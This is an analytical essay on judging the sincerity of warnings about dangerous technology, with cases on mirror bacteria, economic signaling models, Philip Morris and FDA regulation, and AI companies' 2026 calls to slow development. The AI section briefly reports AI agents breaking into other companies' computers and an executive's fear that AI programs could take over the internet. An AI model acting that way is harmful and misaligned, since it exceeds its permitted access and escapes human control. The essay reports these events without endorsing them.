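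By early 2026, Ireland had found no sign of a general moratorium. Fady was disappointed because he thought a promise not to do research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many officials and scientists thought it was too early to act, and asked what would convince them that the time had come.

The firmest rule so far came in July 2026, when the United States included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for high-risk biology. The ban does not apply to other countries or to companies that take no federal money. Eleven days later, Kalra and colleagues urged the government to start on laws and treaties, which take years, and to work with China in particular. They also urged the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so.

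An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment is preparing recommendations for governments. Two of its four chairs, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the 2024 warning, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supplies its secretariat, according to Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. People who raised the alarm are also helping to write the proposed rules, as Paul Berg and his colleagues did in 1975. This time the group includes people from outside the field, such as Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration.

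Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to. BBC Science Focus likewise knew of no group working on it in July 2026, although Kalra and colleagues wrote that month that some laboratories had stated the goal of building one. They may have been referring to older projects. Nobody inspects laboratories for this, so the evidence is again mainly what people in a small field say. Work on detection has begun, and in November *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to recognise mirror life.

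### What the warners had to lose

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who did not sign the paper, called the scientists' approach "a role model of responsible science today" in ZME Science. The scientists had less reason to mislead anyone than most people who issue such warnings. No company sold mirror bacteria, so nobody could hope to damage a competitor or advertise a product by calling them dangerous. Unlike the flu researchers, the scientists had no finished result to defend, and the largest known American grant for the work was less than one percent of its probable cost.

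But for the same reasons, the 38 scientists gave up little by issuing the warning. Most had never worked on mirror cells and gave up nothing. Those who had could move to related research, and the paper asked for no limits on mirror molecules, which some of them study. Oehm runs a company that works on mirror proteins, so the distinction he favours would not restrict his business. That does not make the distinction wrong, since the UN board, which has no such business, drew the same one.

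The best evidence that the warning was sincere comes from the scientists who had led the effort to make mirror bacteria. Adamala and the holders of the 2019 grant gave up an ambitious goal of their own that a public agency had paid them to pursue, and they had to admit that they had overlooked a serious danger in their own project. They lost less than Berg did in 1971, when he put off an experiment that his laboratory was nearly ready to do.

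The temptation to make mirror bacteria may grow. John Glass, another signatory, worried in Noema about what a drug company might one day want to do. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) argues that an agreement is easier to reach while nobody has money or a career invested in breaking it. The paper starts from 1946, when governments tried to control atomic energy after the bomb had already been used. Oehm likewise argues that if scientists wait too long, the research they want to discuss will already have been done.

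Scientists who warn this early have to rely on weak evidence, and they can improve it only up to a point. The gene splicers could relax their rules because years of experiments with weakened bacteria turned out to be harmless. Nobody can safely run such experiments with mirror bacteria, because even the first one made could cause the harm scientists fear. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such work. If the cells react strongly, the case for a ban will be weaker, and the signatories have said they would welcome such evidence. But these tests can't show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a field or a river.

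## How can an outsider tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one?

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had almost nothing to gain from a false alarm and little to give up. Most warners have more at stake. Outsiders seldom see their letters and minutes until years later, and until then have to judge by what the warners say and do in public. Economists have worked out when such behaviour is informative, mostly with examples unrelated to dangerous technology.

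### What a signal has to cost

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but it takes the less able worker twice as much effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

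Suppose reaching this level of education costs the less able worker 1.5 and the able one 0.75. The less able worker would keep only 0.5 of the educated wage of 2, so he is better off taking the wage of 1 without the education. The able worker would keep 1.25, so he studies, and the employer can tell them apart. But if the employer sets the level so low that it costs the less able worker only 0.8, he would keep 1.2, so everyone would study and the employer would learn nothing.

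A signal of sincerity works only if an insincere person loses more by sending it than a sincere one does. A large loss is not enough if it is the same for both. A halt to production can meet this condition. Both kinds of maker lose sales, but the sincere one also believes that the halt may prevent a disaster, which makes up for some of the loss.

Spence was writing about people who, like most job seekers, signal too rarely to build a reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same regulators for decades has a reputation to protect, which gives it another reason to be accurate, though the tobacco companies deceived their regulators for about forty years.

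### Working out the numbers

Suppose an outsider thinks a maker is as likely to be sincere as not, and imagines 100 sincere makers and 100 insincere ones. If 60 of the sincere makers and 30 of the insincere ones would sign a public statement about the danger, then 60 of the 90 signers are sincere, so a signature raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that a maker is sincere from 50 to 67 percent. If 40 sincere makers but only 5 insincere ones would accept a costly halt, then 40 of the 45 who halt are sincere, or 89 percent.

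| What the maker does | Sincere makers | Insincere makers | Chance that the maker is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% |
| Accepts a costly halt | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 89% |
| Signs but does not halt | 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 44% |

The last row applies if everyone who halts also signs. A maker who signs but keeps working then looks only slightly less sincere than before anyone had asked, because most sincere makers in this example also keep working.

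These rates are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between them. If insincere makers signed as often as sincere ones, a signature would leave the outsider 50 percent sure that a maker was sincere. The result also depends on the outsider's initial estimate. Someone who started out thinking that only one maker in ten was sincere would be 47 percent sure after seeing a costly halt.

### What talk can still convey

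A warning can be informative even when the speaker faces no penalty for exaggerating. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a speaker who knows something the listener does not and wants a somewhat different outcome. Suppose an expert knows how dangerous a product is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, but the expert always wants them 10 points stricter. The regulator cannot trust an exact figure, because the expert would have a reason to exaggerate it.

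The expert can still say truthfully whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator then sets the rules at the middle of the range she reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If she knows the danger is 20, she wants rules of 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, she has no reason to lie. But if she wanted rules 25 points stricter than the danger warranted, the regulator could learn nothing from what she said.

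Crawford and Sobel showed that a speaker can tell a listener more as their interests become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof, but the main theorem stands. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), a speaker can tell the listener everything if their interests match exactly, and nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. An interested party's rough claim may therefore deserve more trust than its precise figure.

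*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines statements that fall between claims people can lie about without consequence and facts that listeners can verify. Many corporate statements are of this kind. A company that lies to a court or to its shareholders risks a penalty, so an admission to either is better evidence than the same words in an advertisement.

### Do people believe speakers who argue against their interest?

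In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal who argued against their own interest by calling for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked for the reason in a 1978 experiment, which Wood describes in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978). Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste, which might ruin the company if done quickly or the river if done slowly. A lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry or to environmental interests. Others learned that he was speaking to company workers, or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

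When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he meant what he said but that his background had distorted his view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases he was less persuasive than a speaker who went against expectations. Participants were therefore judging separately whether he was honest and whether he was likely to be right.

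Wood then ran a similar experiment with 288 women students. They read a student's views on free speech, and then his argument for or against restricting pornography on campus. When he took the side they did not expect, they thought he was less biased but no more sincere. The effect on their own opinions was too small to be statistically reliable. Wood reports in her results that students moved more towards the speaker who took the expected side, but says the opposite in her discussion.

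The students also remembered fewer of the arguments when the speaker surprised them. Wood suggests that they took the surprise as reason enough to trust him and paid less attention to what he said. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken, on topics that mattered more to the listeners, found better recall for the surprising speaker. Kotowski reports that later research on a related tactic, in which speakers reveal something damaging about themselves, has commonly produced inconsistent results. The experiments are better evidence that listeners see a surprising speaker as less biased than that he changes their minds.

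### How a rule can pay the company that asks for it

The researchers in these experiments told participants what the speaker's interests were, but outsiders to an industry often have to guess. Companies sometimes favor regulation, though many people assume they always oppose it. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), a law student's article, gives the American railroads as an example. They resisted federal regulation at first, but came to see it as inevitable and then as useful, since it could limit competition between them. Congress created a commission to regulate them in 1887, and for decades historians described this as a victory over the industry.

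The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too, as long as the market price goes up by more than its own cost per unit. Suppose a new rule requires every cigarette maker to run a laboratory costing $10 million a year. A company that sells a billion packs pays one cent a pack, but one that sells 50 million pays 20 cents. If the small companies raise their prices by 20 cents, the large one can raise its price by 10 cents and still be more competitive than before.

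If the large company used to earn 50 cents a pack, it made $500 million a year on a billion packs. Even if the higher price reduces its sales by a tenth, it now earns 60 cents on each of 900 million packs, or $540 million. After paying $10 million for the laboratory, it has $530 million left. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first in the hope of driving others out of business.

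Such a company also needs someone to make a public case for the rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought such sales were wrong, while bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything else. Yandle's account doesn't imply that the Baptists were insincere or that the law was bad.

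### Philip Morris and the law of 2009

Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The company had been asking for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2000, and in June 2009 Congress gave the agency the power to regulate tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

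McDaniel and Malone studied the company's internal papers, which show that it prepared its request carefully. It began discussing a new policy in October 1998, while it was still fighting the FDA in court. Before explaining the change in detail, it asked 12 focus groups which reasons they would believe. They found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company told the public that it wanted stable and predictable rules. Admitting self-interest can therefore be part of a public relations strategy.

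In March 2001 a Philip Morris poll found that 50 percent of adults viewed the company unfavourably, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. That month a senior executive told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make people accept Philip Morris as a normal company. Managers also thought regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of the time would set milder terms than a later Democratic one.

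Opposition from competitors made Philip Morris look more sincere. One of its lawyers told a congressman that the opposition was "actually a good thing" because nobody would then see the bill as pro-tobacco.

Philip Morris did not get everything it had asked for. The table compares its position in 2000 and 2001 with the law, as Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) describe it in *Compromise or Capitulation?*:

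| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power for the FDA to eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Large pictorial warnings on front and back |
| Advertising to adults | No new restrictions | The FDA may restrict it |
| State rules on advertising | Keep the 1965 law that blocked them | States may make their own |

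The law nevertheless suited a company that was already ahead. Most new products needed the FDA's approval, but products on sale by 15 February 2007 did not. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to attract the leader's customers. Glantz and his co-authors, who wanted a stronger law, think even a perfect one would have benefited Philip Morris by preserving the existing market. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the health groups that were the Baptists in Yandle's sense, supported the bill but conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris's position.

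Competitors complained that the law would help Philip Morris, the market leader. In August 2009 R.J. Reynolds and several others challenged the law's advertising rules in court, and Philip Morris did not join them, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*.

Outsiders never agreed about Philip Morris's motives. Barker reports that the chief lobbyist of the American Lung Association was cynical at first but came to believe the company had really changed. A doctor who had long studied the industry suggested calling an earlier version of the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act", and a veteran lobbyist for a competitor found the company's positions "nuts". President Obama presented the law as a victory over the tobacco companies when he signed it, but a spokesman for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, told The Washington Times (2009), "It's important to remember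 we supported this".

Philip Morris has kept most of its lead. In 2025 its Marlboro brand alone had 40.5 percent of American cigarette sales, down 1.2 points in a year, according to Zacks. The company also sells other brands, so its total share has fallen by at most about ten points since 2008. This fits the competitors' prediction but does not prove it right, because loyal customers and older limits on advertising would also have protected Marlboro. The cigarette market has also become less valuable to control. More than half of Americans who use nicotine now choose smoke-free products, according to Altria's *2025 Annual Report*.

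### Five tests and how they can mislead

Outsiders can ask what the warner is giving up, though a sacrifice can be smaller than it seems. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a bill with several provisions that differed from those it had backed before, and the bill failed. McDaniel and Malone think the company probably knew it would fail, in which case the endorsement was a very small sacrifice. The test can also be unfair to sincere people who have nothing to give up, such as the mirror-life scientists, or who continue their work because they expect a less careful competitor to take their place if they stop.

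An outsider can also ask whether the proposed remedy favours the warner, but it nearly always does when the warner is a large company, because almost any safety rule has fixed costs that smaller rivals find harder to cover. The other remedies the company opposes are more revealing. In 2000 Philip Morris's chief lobbyist promised to do everything possible to defeat any bill that repealed a legal protection against certain lawsuits by smokers.

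Someone who gives the same warning in private is more likely to mean it. However, private doubts are not always a sign of deceit. Paul Berg's committee asked for a pause because it could not rule out a danger that most members thought unlikely, and leaked letters calling the danger unlikely would have made them look like hypocrites. Private papers are also hard to obtain without a lawsuit.

People with no stake in the matter can confirm a warning if they have their own information. Robert Watson of NASA was independent of DuPont, but he took the company's word that the CFC market had stopped growing, so his agreement added no evidence. Sometimes there are no independent experts. In June 1945, secrecy kept almost everyone outside the atomic bomb project from checking the Franck committee's warning.

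Finally, outsiders can check whether the warner held the view before it became profitable. This counts in favour of Berg's committee, which decided on its pause a month before Stanford began to consider a patent on gene splicing. But someone who has sincerely worried about floods since childhood may start a company that sells flood barriers, and then have a financial reason to ignore new evidence that floods are becoming rarer. A recent change of mind can also be honest, as with Katarzyna Adamala, who turned against mirror bacteria only after she had worked towards making them.

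### Sincerity and truth

All but one of these tests are about the speaker, and even a reliable judgment of the speaker would not settle whether the danger is real. In 2000 Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) found that the company's managers expected the admission to protect it against future lawsuits by smokers and help it defend against the government's fraud case. The company's own scientists thought nicotine was only one of several causes of addiction. According to a 1996 company document, calling nicotine addictive might be good for public health but "does not appear to be good science". The public statement was correct even though the company acted out of self-interest and had private reservations.

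The gene splicers, by contrast, were sincere about a danger that, as far as anyone has found since, was not there.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product is dangerous, and that a sincere warning from an expert would raise this to 80 percent. An insincere maker would issue the same warning whether or not the product was dangerous, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 50 percent. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a danger must be imaginary because a company profits from mentioning it.

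After the signed statement, the outsider is 67 percent sure that the maker is sincere, which puts the chance of danger at 70 percent (two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 50). If a costly halt makes the outsider 89 percent sure, and reveals nothing else, the chance rises to 77 percent. Compared with the statement, the halt makes the outsider 22 points surer that the maker is sincere, but only 7 points surer that the product is dangerous.

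## How do AI companies' warnings compare with the earlier cases?

Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have signed statements and written essays about the danger of their own products. In 2026, some began to hold back models and training. Outsiders can compare these actions with the warnings, but they do not have internal documents like those of the tobacco companies.

### From a signature to a delay

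AI researchers had imitated the biologists long before that. In February 2009 a panel from the main American association for AI research met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference, to discuss whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, held a larger meeting there in January 2017. The participants agreed on 23 principles, including one calling for strict control of AI systems that improve themselves. The head of DeepMind and a co-founder of OpenAI signed them. But unlike the gene splicers, the AI researchers did not stop any experiments or ask a government agency to write rules.

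The companies' warnings have since become more frequent and more specific.

| Date | Warning | What the companies were doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | All three go on building more powerful models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI for an international body that could slow it | Both file for stock-market listings, and Anthropic releases a new model |
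| July 2026 | Employees of the leading companies ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI | OpenAI pauses some of its training after its AI agents break into other companies' computers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's chief scientist, a departing Anthropic researcher and Anthropic's chief executive warn within a week | OpenAI has just released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic is preparing its listing |
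| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive proposes a legal speed limit, and OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were both concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. OpenAI also treated it as a goal, which it expected to reach by March 2028. Anthropic wanted a pause only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition few people expected to be met soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

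The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signers. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. The letter had support from company leaders as well as employees. The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

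On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X.

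On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had shown in July what a large group of AI programs might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet by infecting other people's computers. This claim is far more specific than the statement he signed in 2023, and outsiders will be able to check it by September 2027.

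### Why many people doubt the warnings

Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, thought the June talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", or promotion before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed for its listing on 1 June, about a week after investors valued it at a reported $965 billion, and called for a coordinated pause three days later. OpenAI, valued at a reported $852 billion, filed on 8 June, the day it published its own proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that companies give up nothing by calling for coordination. It suggested the papers might be "reputational insurance" in case something went wrong, but said both companies might also sincerely want rules that bound everyone.

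The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because both companies had been warning of such dangers for years. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors can sue if it hides them. That legal reason would explain a paragraph in a prospectus better than an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared people would misuse it. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

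Other critics think the companies want rules that would burden their competitors. David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has made a similar argument. So has Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. All three have had interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor, Meta gave its models away while LeCun worked there, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of self-interest should discount these accusations somewhat too.

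The companies' proposals give the accusation some support. In June and July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating the most powerful models. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares them. All three want independent testing before release and a single body to certify models. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, Hassabis wants a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, and Altman wants an international forum. Their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to meet such requirements, which startups and open-source developers lack.

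Open models would be especially hard to fit into such a system, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But the plans apply only to the most powerful models, which very few startups can afford to build. They would probably most threaten competitors, many of them Chinese, whose open models are close behind the leading ones.

Another group of critics thinks the warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, points to job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Kayser-Bril calls talk of extinction the industry's most successful strategy against regulation, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, an academic study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives a different impression. In 100 news articles, it found 249 instances of methods companies can use to capture regulators. The arguments that most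 often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that it harms the national interest. Extinction was not among the most common. Three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters, so the count may not reflect what lobbyists say in private.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that someone in Amodei's position should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. Anthropic was winning the race and expected to tell investors that it could compete for $30 trillion of business. Karpf's objection would stand even if Amodei were sincere.

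### Why some people believe them

Worry about AI is older than these companies. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than ten years later, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Some of the companies' founders had similar fears before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was researching AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

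These early statements are good evidence of what the founders believed at the time, but the founders' emphasis on the danger has varied since. In late 2023, a few months after signing the extinction statement, Altman said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, and changed it again in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether his statements reflect his beliefs or his company's needs.

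If frightening people were a good way to sell AI, other large technology companies should have tried it too. Instead, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about machines matching people. By September 2026, Nadella was among those who welcomed Amodei's call to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with slowing, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). This is a reasonable reply to the charge of marketing, but an incomplete one, because the companies have different incentives. A company that sells little except AI gains more from seeming to have a very powerful model than a company that lives on advertising or office software, and a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

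Some of the people who gave warnings also gave up jobs or money. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped that requirement. Their resignations are hard to explain as marketing for their employers.

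Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Another team leader, Samuel Marks, said that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. Coxon wrote that executives sounded more sensible in the press than they did in private. If so, they are playing down the danger in public, which is the opposite of what they would do if the warnings were advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. But people choose their words when they talk to reporters, and nobody outside the companies has read their internal messages.

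### What the companies have given up

Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing while they warned. In June both were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, five days after calling for a way to pause. It also raised usage limits for programmers, while OpenAI offered business customers two free months of its coding tool. In February Anthropic had revised its safety policy to separate what it would refuse to do even if competitors did it from what it thought the whole industry should avoid but would not give up alone.

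Some companies have also opposed the kind of rules they say they want. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, pointed in September to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped form a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars for "industry-friendly policies", according to Birhane and colleagues. He then co-wrote *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November statement calling for limits.

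In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with Anthropic's public statements, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals could have made the same donation.

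The companies have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. After the July break-ins, OpenAI shut down and locked away the unreleased model that had taken part. A company loses sales by withholding a model, but it may also gain publicity. Mythos, for example, became famous before the public could buy it. Some restrictions were not voluntary. In June the US government took Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market for about three weeks, and it later made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

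Anthropic's training delay is the closest any of the companies has come to the costly halt described in the previous section. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company needed time to improve its security and the alignment of its next model, meaning how well the model does what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company promised not to use a new frontier model to help develop its successors for the first 14 days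 after training it.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Kokotajlo now leads, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study the waiting period. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants as a legal minimum would delay it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

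In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

These estimates are weak evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, because they measure how much the delay helps the world, not how much it hurts Anthropic. Competitors could use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, which would be a large loss for the company even though the delay adds very little safety.

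Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). They had first sold at $83 less than two weeks earlier. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may like a cautious company. But if a delay raises the share price, a company that only wanted to look careful could also delay without losing market value.

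It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's proposal of the same day is a sacrifice. Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone exceeds each limit. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

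Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to slow down in predictable ways that others could verify, not by "ad hoc decisions". He was talking about an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, which has since begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. If the evaluators are free to publish their findings, outsiders will know more about this pause than anyone knew about the gene splicers' moratorium, which nobody inspected.

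### What has happened since

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The news site The Paypers reports that it will apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold is hard to reconcile with the theory that big companies want rules to crush startups. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

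The 2026 warnings can't have caused the California and New York laws, because the governors signed them in 2025. The effect on Congress is clearer. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, members of both parties were calling for regulation. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, said the risks were "dangerous and frightening".

The Trump administration was less willing. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Three weeks later the president and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

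Anthropic, one of the companies that have warned about AI, has also had a serious dispute with the US government. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

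The government's dispute with Anthropic resembles Robert Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance, because in both cases the government treated someone who wanted limits on a weapon as a danger to security. But the dispute with Anthropic was about how the military would use AI, not about the risk of human extinction, and the company was still able to sell shares to the public two months after the appeals court's ruling.

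Opinion polls do not show that the warnings created public fear of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, 61 percent of Americans already said AI could threaten humanity's future. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72 percent of people said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Neither survey measured whether people thought AI companies were honest. According to Axios, the companies find it hard to win trust because most people use AI as a slightly better search engine, and when they hear that it may destroy humanity, they naturally ask why the companies are racing to build it.

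### Which earlier case is the closest?

The companies' reasoning is most like Leo Szilard's in 1939, when he asked for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one. Amodei likewise writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The signers of the July letter wrote that no company can easily slow down alone, much like Frédéric Joliot's objection to Szilard's secrecy pact. Unlike Szilard, the companies sell the technology they warn about.

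The failure of the Baruch Plan, which would have required a rival to accept limits while it was behind, may be a warning for the companies. Amodei wants to coordinate with China but keep American limits on chip exports, and he says a slowdown need not mean the United States losing its lead. Beijing objected within two days.

AI companies are in a business position similar to DuPont's with CFCs in 1986. Like DuPont, they want rules that also bind their competitors, and they have no substitute ready to sell. But DuPont knew where to look for a substitute, and CFCs were a small part of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a long halt would put both companies at risk. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt them less, and it might protect the leaders' positions, as the 2009 tobacco law helped protect Philip Morris.

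The biologists of 1974 asked for much less than a general pause. Amodei has proposed that companies wait briefly before using a new model to build the next one. This is closer to the biologists' moratorium, which was also short and covered only part of the work. But his proposal needs a law to bind competitors who would not join voluntarily, whereas nearly everyone in the biologists' small field agreed to the moratorium.

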